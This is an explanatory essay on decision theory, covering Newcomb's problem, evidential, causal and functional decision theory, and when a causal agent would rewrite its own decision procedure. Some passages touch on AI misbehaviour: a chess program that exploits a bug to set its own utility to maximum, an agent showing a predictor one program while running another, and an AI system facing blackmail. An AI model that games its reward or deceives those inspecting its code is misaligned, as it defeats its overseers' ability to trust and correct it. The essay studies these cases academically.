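# Would consequentialist agents adopt better decision procedures?

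## Newcomb's problem and the competing decision procedures

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what each option will lead to. The standard advice is to maximise expected utility, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome of an option by that outcome's probability, adding up the results, and picking the option with the highest total. Philosophers disagree about which probabilities to use, and their answers lead to different decision procedures, the methods an agent actually uses to choose. In some situations, agents who use one procedure reliably end up better off than agents who use another, so an agent that cares only about results might have reason to change how it decides.

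Suppose a woman learns on Monday that on Friday she will be offered two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one. She may take both or only the opaque one, and she keeps what is inside. On Wednesday a predictor with a record of 99% accuracy will study her, then put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expects her to take only that box, and nothing if it expects her to take both. She has always thought it sensible to take both, since nothing she does on Friday can change the contents. A friend who has watched the game many times tells her that nearly all the people who take one box leave with $1,000,000, while nearly all those who take both leave with $1,000. Would she turn herself into someone who takes one box before the predictor studies her, and if so, what sort of decision-maker would she become?

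### Newcomb's problem

Without the early warning, this is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). The paper describes a being whose predictions the player has every reason to trust. The player knows the rules and the predictor's record, but not what the opaque box contains.

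| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Player takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Player takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

One way to compare the options is to ask how much money a player should expect on learning that she has taken each of them. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use a predictor who is right 99% of the time, which gives:

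One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

By this reckoning "one-boxing" wins by $979,000.

The case for "two-boxing" rests on dominance. One option dominates another if it does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. If the opaque box is full, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and taking one yields $1,000,000. If it is empty, taking both yields $1,000 and taking one yields nothing. Two-boxing yields $1,000 more in either case, so the player does not need to know how good the predictor is. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds a version of the argument in which a friend can see into the opaque box and has agreed to signal which choice would leave the player richer. She will signal "both" whatever she sees. The player knows this in advance, and so can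 take her advice without looking at the signal.

But dominance arguments can go wrong. A student might reason that she will either pass or fail her exam, that studying is wasted effort either way, and that she therefore shouldn't study. She mistakenly treats passing as independent of studying. The dispute over Newcomb's problem is about which kind of independence a dominance argument requires. The contents of the box are causally independent of the player's choice, because nothing she does on Friday can affect what happened on Wednesday. But they are not probabilistically independent of it, because her choice is strong evidence about what the predictor did. Someone who thinks probabilistic independence is the kind that matters will think the two-boxer is repeating the student's mistake.

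### Evidential and causal expected utility

Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells an agent to choose the option that, taken as evidence, indicates the best expected outcome. It scores an option *A* by

EU_e(*A*) = Σ P(*S* | *A*) × U(*A*, *S*)

In this formula, *S* is a possible state of the world, such as "the box is full" or "the box is empty", and Σ adds up the terms for all such states. P(*S* | *A*) is the agent's probability for *S* given that it takes *A*, and U(*A*, *S*) is the value to the agent of taking *A* when *S* holds. The calculation that gave $990,000 and $11,000 used this formula with money as the measure of value. An agent that uses EDT as its decision procedure (an "evidential agent") takes one box.

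Causal decision theory (CDT) tells an agent to choose the option that would cause the best outcome in expectation. In the version of the philosopher David Lewis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets beside several others, the score is

EU_c(*A*) = Σ P(*K*) × U(*A*, *K*)

Each *K* is a complete hypothesis about cause and effect, specifying which of the things that matter to the agent her present act would influence, and how. The probability of *K* is not conditional on *A*. In Newcomb's problem, the two hypotheses are that the million is there whatever the player does and that it is missing whatever she does. If *p* is her probability that the million is there, one-boxing scores *p* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing scores *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing scores $1,000 more for every value of *p*, so a "causal agent" takes both boxes.

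EDT looks worse in other cases. In one example, smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both a taste for smoking and cancer. Schwarz gives smoking a value of 1 and cancer a value of −10, and sets the probability of cancer at 0.8 for someone who smokes and 0.2 for someone who does not. Smoking then has an evidential score of −7 and abstaining a score of −2. The evidential agent gives up a pleasure to avoid bad news about a gene it already has or lacks, while the causal agent smokes. Some defenders of EDT reply that an agent who notices its own craving has already received the bad news, so smoking adds no further evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a version of EDT with this repair also two-boxes in Newcomb's problem.

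Puzzles of this family are Newcomb-like problems: the option taken is evidence about something important that it does not cause.

Two-boxers have long had to explain why they end up poorer than one-boxers. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), answered that they never had a choice about the million, since "the riches were reserved for the irrational." He then tried to show that one-boxers must accept the same point, because a predictor could also reward whatever choice *they* consider irrational. The attempt failed, as he admitted. If the player believes a predictor will reward some choice, that choice becomes the best one by evidential standards, so the predictor can reward evidential irrationality only by surprising the player. Lewis called the result a standoff. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, counts fifty-seven years of debate without a consensus.

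The woman on Monday is in a different position from the player Lewis had in mind. Neal, a statistician who favours two-boxing against any predictor that could actually exist, insists that the player must have ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes. Earlier thinking might causally influence the prediction, and then EDT and CDT would no longer conflict. He also makes an exception for near-perfect predictors, arguing that such accuracy would require simulating the player's thoughts, and that a player who cannot tell whether she is the simulated one has a causal reason to take one box. Because earlier thinking might affect the prediction, even a convinced two-boxer can grant that it pays to become a one-boxer beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this as a position open to causal theorists, who can hold that cultivating the disposition is rational although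 the act it leads to is not. Whether that position is stable depends on how a decision procedure relates to a criterion of rightness, which is a standard for whether a choice is rational, whatever method the agent used to reach it, but the woman can answer her practical question without settling this.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy

Predictors that are right 99% of the time are rare, but an agent can face a Newcomb-like problem without one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who cannot communicate each choose to cooperate or defect. They play only once, so neither can reward or punish the other later. The table shows each player's payoff, with the row player's first.

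| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the other player is an exact copy, such as a second computer running the same program on the same inputs. An evidential agent cooperates because it reasons that its copy will almost certainly make the same choice, giving it 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects. A causal agent assigns some probability *q* to the copy's cooperating and holds *q* fixed, since its own choice has no causal effect on the copy's. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 2*q*, and defecting has 3*q* + (1 − *q*) = 2*q* + 1, so the agent defects. Its copy does the same, and each gets 1, although each would have got 2 if both had cooperated.

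Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the two puzzles are the same. In his version of the dilemma, each prisoner can take a thousand dollars, and each gets a million if and only if the other declines the thousand. The other prisoner's choice plays the role of the prediction. No one has to predict anything, as long as some process that the agent can't causally affect tends to match its choice. Even a slight tendency can be enough, since Lewis calculated that with these prizes, evidential and causal reasoning recommend different choices once the agent thinks the process is more than 50.05% reliable. The threshold is higher for the payoffs in the table, where an evidential agent cooperates only if it thinks the chance of a matching choice is above 75%.

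If the procedures conflicted only when an agent faced an almost infallible predictor, the agent could reasonably ignore the conflict. But a weak resemblance between agents can be enough to create one, and such resemblances are much more common. How often real agents have good evidence of a resemblance is a separate question.

### Updateless procedures and functional decision theory

EDT and CDT both rank single acts, given everything the agent has observed so far. An updateless procedure instead ranks policies, which specify what to do for each observation the agent might make. The agent chooses the policy that looked best before any observation, then does what it prescribes for the actual observation. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, write the causal version as E[*U* | do(policy)], the expected utility *U* if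 an intervention set the agent's policy and only the effects of that change followed. They stress that the agent must switch both from acts to policies and from current beliefs to prior ones. An agent that ranks policies but still conditions on what it has seen will normally make the same choice as one that ranks acts. This matters most when the player sees the prediction before choosing, as when both boxes are transparent.

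Under functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision algorithm wherever anyone runs or predicts that algorithm. They compare this to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither influences the other, yet anyone who imagines 6288 + 1048 having a different sum imagines both screens changing. An FDT agent treats an accurate predictor like a second calculator, so it takes one box. It also smokes, because the cancer gene is only correlated with its decision and does not compute it. The theory's weak point is working out what would be different if an algorithm had a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a satisfactory general method for this, and MacDermott and colleagues add that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an agent would discover such dependences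 from observation and experiment.

| Procedure | What the agent ranks | Newcomb's problem | Dilemma against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | acts, by what they indicate | one box | cooperate |
| CDT | acts, by what they cause | both boxes | defect |
| Updateless EDT | policies, by what they indicate | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | policies, by what they cause | one box | defect |
| FDT | outputs of its algorithm, across all instances | one box | cooperate |

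An agent that follows updateless CDT ranks policies instead of single acts but keeps CDT's view of causation. It takes one box in Newcomb's problem because its policy causes the predictor's forecast. It could still defect against its own copy, since its policy does not cause the copy's policy. Their programs match because they have a common origin, and physically altering one would not change the other.

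### Consequentialist agents and switching

Here, a consequentialist agent is one that chooses only by the expected consequences of its options. Causal and evidential agents both qualify, though they calculate those expectations differently. The term does not imply any moral outlook. Consequentialism in ethics is the view that the rightness of an act depends on its consequences, and a person may hold that view while making daily decisions by promises, rules and habit. A player who wants only money can be a perfect consequentialist agent without holding it.

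Some writers on bargaining use "consequentialist" more narrowly. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) applies it to agents that disregard historical facts, such as whether someone's malicious behaviour created their current options. He wanted to avoid a definition so loose that obeying the moral law would count as a consequence and everyone would be a consequentialist, and he described his own as somewhat fuzzy. Under his definition, an agent is not a consequentialist if it refuses a demand because someone engineered the situation to extract it, even if its refusals serve it well overall.

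An agent switches when it replaces its decision procedure, whether by rewriting itself, training itself, or handing control to a successor. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander 2026) makes this idea exact with causal models that have separate variables for the agent's act, its beliefs about the world, and the decision theory it follows. An ordinary choice sets only the act, while a switch changes the theory and may therefore change every later act. Binding is more limited than switching because it irrevocably fixes some future choices but leaves the procedure for making the others unchanged. The woman binds herself if she hires a guard on Monday to keep her away from the transparent box, and she switches if she becomes a person who sees no reason to reach for it.

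Sjölander proposes to judge a decision theory by how well a population would fare if someone imposed the theory on all its members, for example through education or policy. That is a reasonable test of performance, but an agent deciding for itself whether to switch must judge the candidates by the procedure it already has. That procedure may undervalue a better one or recommend it only for certain occasions.

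The woman's case raises three questions about consequentialist agents in general. Would such an agent switch decision procedures, and does it matter whether the offer comes on Monday or Thursday? What would it switch to, given that an agent reasoning its way out of CDT might not arrive at EDT, FDT or any other procedure philosophers have named? And which procedures would prevail once many agents had switched and were competing, when each agent's success depends on the procedures the others have adopted?

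## When a causal agent would replace its own procedure

On Friday a causal agent takes both boxes, since nothing it does then can change their contents. On Monday, before the predictor has looked, it can change how it decides. If that change would alter what the predictor finds on Wednesday, it would help cause the million to be in the box. A causal agent values an option by what it causes, so CDT can recommend that an agent stop using CDT.

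In *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*, Soares (2014) predicts that any sufficiently powerful intelligence using CDT would soon rewrite itself to use something else. In a commenter's account below the post, the agent rewrites its own source code, the predictor scans the code and fills the boxes, and the agent then takes one box and leaves with the million. Every cause in this account comes before its effect. But the account assumes that the scan comes after the rewriting and that the prediction depends on the code, and a predictor's record of 99% accuracy doesn't guarantee either.

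### The procedure as a cause of the prediction

In Sjölander's model of Newcomb's problem, let *A* be 1 if the agent takes both boxes and 0 if it takes one, and let *Y* be 1 if the predictor expects both and 0 if it expects one. With *x* for the small prize and *z* for the large one, the agent receives

U = *xA* + *z*(1 − *Y*)

The act comes too late to affect the prediction. The agent's decision theory is a separate variable and may affect it, since a predictor might observe things the theory influences, such as eye movements, body language or neural activity. The model also contains background facts such as age, sex and education, which can influence both the agent's theory and the prediction.

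Suppose someone sets the agent's theory from outside, and let *t* be the probability of a two-box prediction when the theory is CDT. Installing EDT instead lowers that probability by some amount Δ. A causal agent takes both boxes and an evidential agent takes one, so their expected payoffs are

CDT: *x* + *z*(1 − *t*)

EDT: *z*(1 − *t* + Δ)

CDT does better if Δ is below *x*/*z*, and EDT does better if Δ is above it. With prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, the threshold is 0.001, so installing EDT has to lower the chance of a two-box prediction by only a tenth of a percentage point to make up for the forgone $1,000.

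Δ measures how the prediction would change if someone changed a player's theory and left her background alone, which is different from the predictor's accuracy. A predictor that is right about 99% of players of each kind expects two-boxing from 99% of two-boxers and 1% of one-boxers. That difference of 0.98 is an association across players, and it leads an evidential agent to take one box. With the same accuracy, Δ could be 0.98 if the predictor works entirely from signs of the theory, or zero if it works entirely from age and education and these happen to correlate with the choice.

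So the friend who has watched the game many times has not yet told the woman what she needs to know. She would learn more from hearing about players who changed their minds shortly before the predictor studied them. If recent converts to one-boxing find the million about as often as lifelong one-boxers do, the predictor is probably detecting the procedure itself. Even this evidence could mislead, because people who convert may always have differed from those who don't in ways the predictor could see. Assigning procedures to players at random would remove that doubt.

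Sjölander also proves, more generally, that CDT does at least as well as any theory that makes every agent choose the same act, provided that the agents have correct beliefs and their theory affects their welfare only through the acts it leads to. Newcomb's problem violates the second condition whenever the theory influences the prediction. Sjölander mentions that the condition could also fail without a predictor, if following CDT made people so introspective that their well-being suffered. They might then gain by dropping CDT even if it always picked the best act.

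An agent that is free to choose any procedure could also choose one that randomises. Sjölander shows that the best probability of two-boxing is sometimes strictly between 0 and 1, at the point where a small increase in it raises the probability of a two-box prediction by *x*/*z* times that increase. In Neal's example of such a case, the predictor runs three simulations of the player, each of which randomises independently, and goes by the majority. Occasional two-boxing then carries little risk, because the player loses the million only if at least two of the simulations two-box. The best procedure takes both boxes about once in 6,000 games, and its expected payoff is eight cents above $1,000,000. For practical purposes, the causal agent's choice is still between CDT and a procedure that takes one box.

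### From a policy for everyone to one agent's choice

Sjölander's comparison suits a policy-maker who sets everyone's theory, but an agent considering its own future also needs to know, among other things, how much its own switch would change the prediction about itself. In Sjölander's model, the prediction about each agent depends only on that agent's properties, so it makes no difference whether the policy-maker converts one person or everyone. Many real predictors learn from other people's choices, so how many people switch can matter a great deal.

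Good results for a policy are weak evidence that an individual would gain by adopting it alone. Neal's "impersonal" Newcomb problem is an extreme example. The predictor samples a population, estimates what share takes one box, and makes the same prediction for every player. If the majority takes one box, every opaque box contains $1 million, and otherwise they are all empty. A policy-maker who converts the whole population to one-boxing before the sample is taken makes everyone a millionaire, but a single person who converts almost certainly doesn't change the prediction and ends up $1,000 poorer than if she had taken both boxes.

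The policy-maker also acts before the predictor does, and needs no resources to make the change. An individual may be unsure whether the predictor has already examined them, and rewriting or retraining oneself can take substantial resources. The calculation below adds both factors to Sjölander's model and does not come from his paper.

Let *q* be the agent's probability that the prediction is still to come, and *c* the cost of switching in dollars. Δ is now the agent's own estimate of how much its switch would lower the chance of a two-box prediction if the switch comes in time. Suppose the switch is unconditional, so that the agent will take one box on Friday whatever it learns about the timing. The expected payoffs are

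Keep CDT: *x* + *z*(1 − *t*)

Switch: *z*(1 − *t*) + *q*Δ*z* − *c*

Switching is worthwhile if *q*Δ*z* > *x* + *c*. The agent always gives up the small prize and pays the cost of switching, but its chance of the large prize improves only if it has switched in time.

If the association between choice and prediction is due entirely to the procedure, then Δ = 0.98 for the woman's predictor, and the expected gain from switching is $980,000 × *q* − $1,000 − *c*.

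| Probability that the prediction is still to come | Cost of switching | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $979,000 |
| 1 | $100,000 | $879,000 |
| 0.5 | $100,000 | $389,000 |
| 0.1 | $100,000 | −$3,000 |
| 0.01 | $0 | $8,800 |
| 0.001 | $0 | −$20 |
| 0 | $0 | −$1,000 |

On Monday the woman is certain that the prediction is still to come, so she should be willing to pay up to $979,000 out of her later winnings to become a one-boxer. On Thursday, if she is sure the predictor has kept to its schedule, she should refuse to switch even for free. But if she thinks there is a 1% chance that the predictor is running late and will study her on Friday morning, a free switch is worth $8,800 to her. She should accept a free switch whenever she puts that chance above about 1 in 980.

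These results depend heavily on the prizes. If the large prize were only ten times the small one, a free switch would be worthwhile only if *q*Δ exceeded 0.1. The results also leave out the agent's other decisions, except where *c* includes them. An agent that turned itself into an evidential agent would one-box on Friday, but it would also give up smoking in the case of the cancer gene, which by causal standards is a pure loss. Binding might get the same prediction with less loss. If the predictor takes account of the guard the woman hires to keep her from the transparent box, she doesn't need to change how she makes any other choice.

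The agent could also do better by making the switch conditional, so that it takes one box only if the predictor looked after the change. It then keeps the $1,000 whenever the switch comes too late, as long as it knows by Friday which came first. The expected gain becomes *q*(Δ*z* − *x*) − *c*. If *q* is 0.001 and *c* is zero, the agent expects to gain $979 instead of losing $20. A causal agent therefore has a reason to write the date of the switch into its new procedure. It does so in Son-of-CDT, the name for whatever procedure a causal agent would install if it could install any.

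### What the predictor looks at

Neal mainly asks what a player should do once the boxes are filled, and he argues that the answer depends on how the predictor works. How the predictor works also determines whether switching decision procedures earlier could have affected the prediction.

Neal first describes a predictor that sorts people into categories. It might record whether a player was born in North America, has taken a philosophy course, is under 180 cm tall, and has a brain volume above 1,300 cm³. These four facts give sixteen categories, and the predictor looks up how often earlier players in each one took a single box. Even rough information can be enough. One of Neal's examples has only two categories: 80% of the population, of whom 5% take one box, and the remaining 20%, of whom 55% do. If the predictor makes some of its predictions at random, it can correctly predict 77% of one-boxers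 and 77% of two-boxers. This is well above 50.05%, the accuracy at which evidential and causal reasoning start to recommend different choices. Neal thinks that someone with enough money and few scruples could build such a predictor today.

Switching to one-boxing does not change a player's height or birthplace. If a predictor uses only such facts, Δ is zero, and a causal agent keeps its procedure however accurate the predictor is.

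Other facts about a player are easier to change. Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, where the predictor might rely on church membership lists, library loans, bowling scores or restaurant orders. If a player learns in advance that the predictor uses library loans, and that readers of *The Divine Comedy* tend to take one box, she can borrow the book and later take both boxes. If this fools the predictor, she leaves with $1,001,000, more than any one-boxer can win. Neal also discusses a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger in which an oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. Changing her mind about decision theory would not have helped that contestant, though dropping out might have.

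An agent that can change the signs the predictor reads without changing its procedure prefers to do so, because it then gets the favorable prediction and keeps the $1,000. Replacing the procedure is the best option only when the predictor reads the procedure or signs that the agent cannot easily fake. A predictor that reads source code is the obvious example, but even then the agent gains nothing by switching if it can show the predictor one program and run another.

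A predictor might instead measure the player's brain and simulate her thoughts. This is Neal's exception, in which the player might herself be the simulation, which he assumes would be conscious. If she is real, taking one box costs her $1,000. If she is simulated, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real player's box. Giving each possibility a probability of one half, she expects one-boxing to bring

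0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

more than two-boxing. The agent therefore has no need to replace CDT. The argument requires that the simulated player care what the real one receives. Neal finds it bizarre to suppose otherwise, but he accepts that a player who would not care, if she were the simulation, should go back to two-boxing by causal standards. An agent that expected to reason in that way would again have a motive to switch before the predictor measured its brain.

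| What the predictor uses | Effect of an early switch on the prediction | What a causal agent does beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Birthplace, height and the record of similar people | none | keeps CDT |
| A sign the agent can change separately, such as library loans | none, unless the sign changes too | changes the sign and keeps CDT |
| The procedure itself, read from source code or brain measurements | makes a one-box prediction much more likely | switches, if the gain exceeds the cost |
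| A simulation that shares the agent's goals and that the agent cannot tell from itself | little, since CDT already takes one box | keeps CDT |

Neal doubts that anyone could simulate a human being well enough to predict every player. Current technology is far from able to do this, quantum physics rules out a perfect copy, and some people's choices may depend on tiny details of memory or timing. A program on a digital computer is much easier to simulate, because its operator can duplicate its exact state and run the duplicate on a faster machine in the same artificial environment. Neal leaves open whether the right choice would be the same for such a program as for a human.

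Soares and a commenter on his post disagree about how often real agents face a predictor that reads their procedure. Soares says that it happens whenever knowledge of an agent's decision theory leaks to others, and that people leak such knowledge all the time, since they make split-second judgements of one another's trustworthiness. The commenter objects that mind reading is uncommon in the real world. Neither gives a measurement. Soares's position has some support, because when the prizes are as unequal as Newcomb's, even a slight ability to read a causal agent's procedure is enough to give the agent a reason to replace it. But people who judge trustworthiness often rely on reputation and manner, which an agent can sometimes change without changing how it decides.

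### The same offer before and after copying

In the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, no one predicts anything, but timing matters in the same way. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, show this with a causal agent that gets two chances to rewrite itself:

1. The agent may replace its decision procedure.
2. Someone makes an exact copy of the agent.
3. The agent and its copy may each replace their procedures.
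4. The two play the Prisoner's Dilemma once.

The payoffs are those of the earlier table.

If the agent keeps CDT at step 1, the copying will produce two causal agents, both will defect, and it will get 1. If it installs a procedure that cooperates, the copy will have that procedure too, both players will cooperate, and it will get 2. CDT recommends the switch because the rewriting happens before the copying and so causally affects both players' moves.

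Suppose the agent didn't rewrite itself at step 1 and has reached step 3. Rewriting itself now would change only its own program, not the copy's. As in the ordinary game, whatever the chance that the copy will cooperate, installing cooperation yields 1 less than keeping CDT and defecting, so the agent refuses. The copy reasons identically, so both defect and each gets 1, which is 1 less than the agent would have got by installing cooperation at step 1.

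Switching early can be better even if the copy is imperfect. Suppose the two players' moves match with probability *m* whichever procedure the agent installs. Switching at step 1 then yields 2*m*, and keeping CDT yields *m* + 3(1 − *m*) = 3 − 2*m*. Switching is better if *m* is above 75%, the same threshold above which an evidential agent cooperates in the ordinary game. At 90%, the expected payoffs are 1.8 for switching and 1.2 for keeping CDT. Before the copying, a causal agent treats the match between the players as something its choice will bring about, but afterwards it treats the match as a coincidence it cannot influence.

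Installing plain cooperation is best only if the program can't tell which of the two players it is. Soares raises this complication in his post, where the players sit in a red room and a green room, and handles it by imagining a program that can't see the colours. If it could, a selfish agent that expected to end up in the red room would prefer to install "defect in red, cooperate in green", which would give it a payoff of 3. An agent that thought it was equally likely to end up in either room would expect only 1.5 from that program, and would do better to install cooperation in both.

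Soares and Fallenstein conclude that having preferences and maximising expected utility are not enough to determine which act is best. The agent wants the same things at step 1 and step 3, but it works out what would happen if it acted differently in a different way, because by step 3 it can no longer affect its copy. They call the combination of preferences and a method for working this out an "optimization target", and say that CDT's target drifts. An agent at step 1 can foresee the drift and has a reason to prevent it. With these payoffs, it should be willing to give up as much as 1 unit to do so.

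A defender of CDT can accept every step of this and deny that anything has gone wrong. They could say that the agent is in a worse position at step 3 than it was at step 1, like someone who tries to buy insurance after a fire. Soares and Fallenstein agree with CDT about one version of step 3. If an outside programmer can edit one of the two players after the copying, the programmer should make it defect, since the edit will not affect the other player. They disagree with CDT when the player edits itself. Both players are running the computation that produces the decision to edit, so in Soares and Fallenstein's view each should expect the other to make the same edit. The programmer's edit and the player's own edit may be physically the same. The dispute is over whether an agent should consider what follows logically from its decision as well as what its decision causes.

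A decision procedure is self-recommending if an agent using it would rate adopting it at least as highly as adopting any rival. Soares and Fallenstein say that CDT is not self-recommending, which is correct at step 1. At step 3, though, a causal agent rates CDT above the cooperative procedure. Whether the agent wants to keep CDT therefore depends on when it compares the two. This leaves it exposed to anyone who still has its code from before the switch, as in Soares and Fallenstein's Retro Blackmail case.

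### What the agent has to foresee

An agent can have a good reason to switch procedures and fail to notice it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies agents whose every action both does something to the world and chooses the policy that will select the next action. It distinguishes three ways such an agent might value its options.

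"Hedonistic" agents judge each future outcome by whatever goals they will have at the time. The paper proves that it is optimal for such an agent to adopt a goal that gives everything the highest possible score. Its example is a chess program that exploits a bug in its text interface to set its own utility to 1 permanently, after which it has no reason to win. A hedonistic agent in the woman's position would likewise have no reason to care about the boxes once it had changed its goal.

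"Ignorant" agents keep their present goals, but they predict their own behaviour as though their present policy would keep making the choices. In the paper's model they are indifferent between self-modifications, and may damage themselves by accident. If an ignorant agent knew that a predictor was about to read its code, it would overvalue rewriting itself by $1,000. It would expect the rewrite to bring it the million, but would also expect to take both boxes on Friday, because it would not see that the rewrite changes what it does.

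"Realistic" agents judge the future by their present goals and predict it from the policy they are about to install. For such an agent, the value of an action is

E[*u* + γ × *V*(new policy)]

Here *u* is the utility of what happens next, and *V*(new policy) is the value of everything the new policy will go on to do. The agent measures both by its present goals. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later results count for less. This kind of agent would value the switch correctly on Monday. It sees that its future self will not take the $1,000 and still counts this as a loss, but accepts it to get the million.

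Yet the paper's main theorem seems to imply that a realistic agent would never make such a switch. If the agent's initial policy is best by its own standards, every policy it later adopts will act just as well by those standards, so its self-modifications are essentially harmless. It may rewrite its code to run faster, but it has nothing to gain from choosing differently. The theorem assumes that the agent's observations do not depend on its self-modifications. Everitt and colleagues describe this assumption as mainly technical, and reasonable if the agent's internals have some integrity. The assumption fails if a predictor reads the agent's code and fills a box accordingly, because what the agent finds in the box then depends on how it has rewritten itself.

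Sjölander's theorem in favour of CDT needed a very similar assumption, that a decision theory affects welfare only through the acts it produces. Sjölander works on causal inference in statistics, and Everitt and colleagues work on the theory of reinforcement learning, but they reach much the same conclusion. When the world responds only to what an agent does, an agent that already chooses well by causal standards has no reason to choose differently. It may have a reason when something in the world also responds to how it decides.

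The new procedure must also last until Friday. Suppose the woman only resolves on Monday to take one box. On Friday she will still be a causal agent, so she will reconsider and find that taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more. A predictor able to read her procedure would see on Wednesday that she was going to take both, despite her resolution. She therefore has to change whatever will make the choice on Friday. A program with access to its own code might do this in a moment, while a person would need training, habit or someone else to hold her to one box.

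Finally, an agent can only judge changes to itself using its current beliefs, which may be wrong. Everitt and colleagues assume that their agents know what each self-modification would do, and they say that future work should relax this assumption. A realistic agent with mistaken beliefs can make harmful changes. For instance, it may stop exploring because its beliefs imply that exploration lowers its expected utility, and then never discover that those beliefs were wrong. Similarly, a causal agent that is sure nobody can read its code will see no gain in switching, even if a predictor that can read it is about to arrive. Another commenter on Soares's post observes that a self-improving agent also uses its current decision theory to predict which changes would be improvements, and a faulty theory can make those predictions wrong. Agents that start with different theories may therefore install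 different replacements even if they agree about all the facts.

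## What a causal agent would replace it with

A causal agent would replace its decision procedure with Son-of-CDT, which gives up $1,000 to influence a prediction only if the switch came in time to affect it. The agent compares replacements by what installing each one would cause, and installing a procedure can't affect anything that has already happened. So even a causal agent that has watched one-boxers get rich would not turn itself into an evidential agent or an FDT agent, both of which take one box.

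### The cut-off at the moment of switching

Soares and Fallenstein give the rule in general form. A causal agent that can rewrite itself at time *t* will install a procedure that forever after does what would have been best according to a causal comparison made at *t*. In symbols, it installs the program π with the highest value of

E[*U* | do(program at time *t* = π)]

The agent counts only the effects of the change, as in the formula for updateless CDT, so everything settled before *t* stays the same whichever program it considers. An ordinary causal agent's optimization target drifts because the agent makes a new comparison each time it acts, with a later starting point. Installing the new procedure stops the drift by fixing the starting point at *t*.

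Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, an online article that defends FDT and related theories, describes a CDT agent that gains the ability to rewrite itself at 7 a.m. It will later face Newcomb's problem, where a predictor makes its forecast at 9 a.m. from a scan of the agent's brain. If the scan takes place at 8 a.m., the agent wants its successor to take one box, since the scan will pick up the new program. If the scan took place at 6 a.m., the agent wants its successor to take both, since it can't change what the scan recorded. The predictor may be equally accurate in both cases, because someone who studies the agent at 6 a.m. can foresee how it will rewrite itself at 7.

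The successor likewise cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma with a copy made after 7 a.m. and defects against one made before, as in Soares and Fallenstein's four-step case. When an older copy gets the chance, it also rewrites itself into the same program. The two players then defect against each other even though they run identical code.

| Situation | EDT | FDT | Successor installed at 7 a.m. |
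|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor scans the agent at 8 a.m. | one box | one box | one box |
| Predictor scanned the agent at 6 a.m. | one box | one box | both boxes |
| Dilemma against a copy made after 7 a.m. | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |
| Dilemma against a copy made before 7 a.m. | cooperate | cooperate | defect |
| A gene causes both smoking and cancer | abstain | smoke | smoke |

Updateless CDT comes closer to Son-of-CDT than EDT or FDT does. Soares and Fallenstein say that choosing whole policies is essentially what CDT would prescribe to prevent the drift. But an updateless agent relies on its prior beliefs, while a causal agent choosing a successor uses everything it knows at *t*. If the causal agent has already seen at 7 a.m. that a transparent box is full, its successor will take both boxes, whereas updateless CDT would take one. Updateless CDT could also defect against a copy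 made later, whereas Son-of-CDT cooperates, because a program installed before the copying causes both players' moves.

Binding is a less reliable way to stop the drift, because the agent may later want to undo it. In an example from Arbital, a causal agent pays $100 for an assistant to threaten to shoot it if it takes the transparent box. Shortly before the choice, it unexpectedly gets the chance to send the assistant away for another $100. It accepts, even if it believes that the predictor foresaw this and left the opaque box empty. It ends up with $800 after expenses, when it could have had $999,900. If the agent had installed Son-of-CDT before the predictor looked, it would have turned the second offer down.

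According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, any further agents the successor creates keep the same cut-off, which is the moment the original causal agent first wrote code. A program that the successor installs at noon will therefore take one box when the predictor relies on a scan from 8 a.m., even though the scan is older than the program. It will still take both boxes when the scan dates from 6 a.m.

### Retro Blackmail

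In the examples so far, the agent loses at most one good outcome in a puzzle because of the cut-off. Soares and Fallenstein devised Retro Blackmail to show that someone could exploit the cut-off to take a great deal of money from the agent. In this scenario, a wealthy AI system faces a researcher who is known for honesty and has the system's original source code. The researcher can release a virus that will do $150 million of damage to each of them unless the system pays $100 million to deactivate it. Being risk-averse, the researcher will release the virus only if confident that the system will pay.

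The system knows all this. It can also rewrite itself after the researcher gets the code but before the researcher decides about the virus. The researcher knows this, and so has to predict from the original code both whether the system will rewrite itself and whether it will pay.

| What the original code leads the system to do | What the researcher does | System's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite itself so that it never pays | predicts refusal and keeps the virus back | $0 |
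| Keep a procedure that pays | predicts payment and releases the virus | $100 million |

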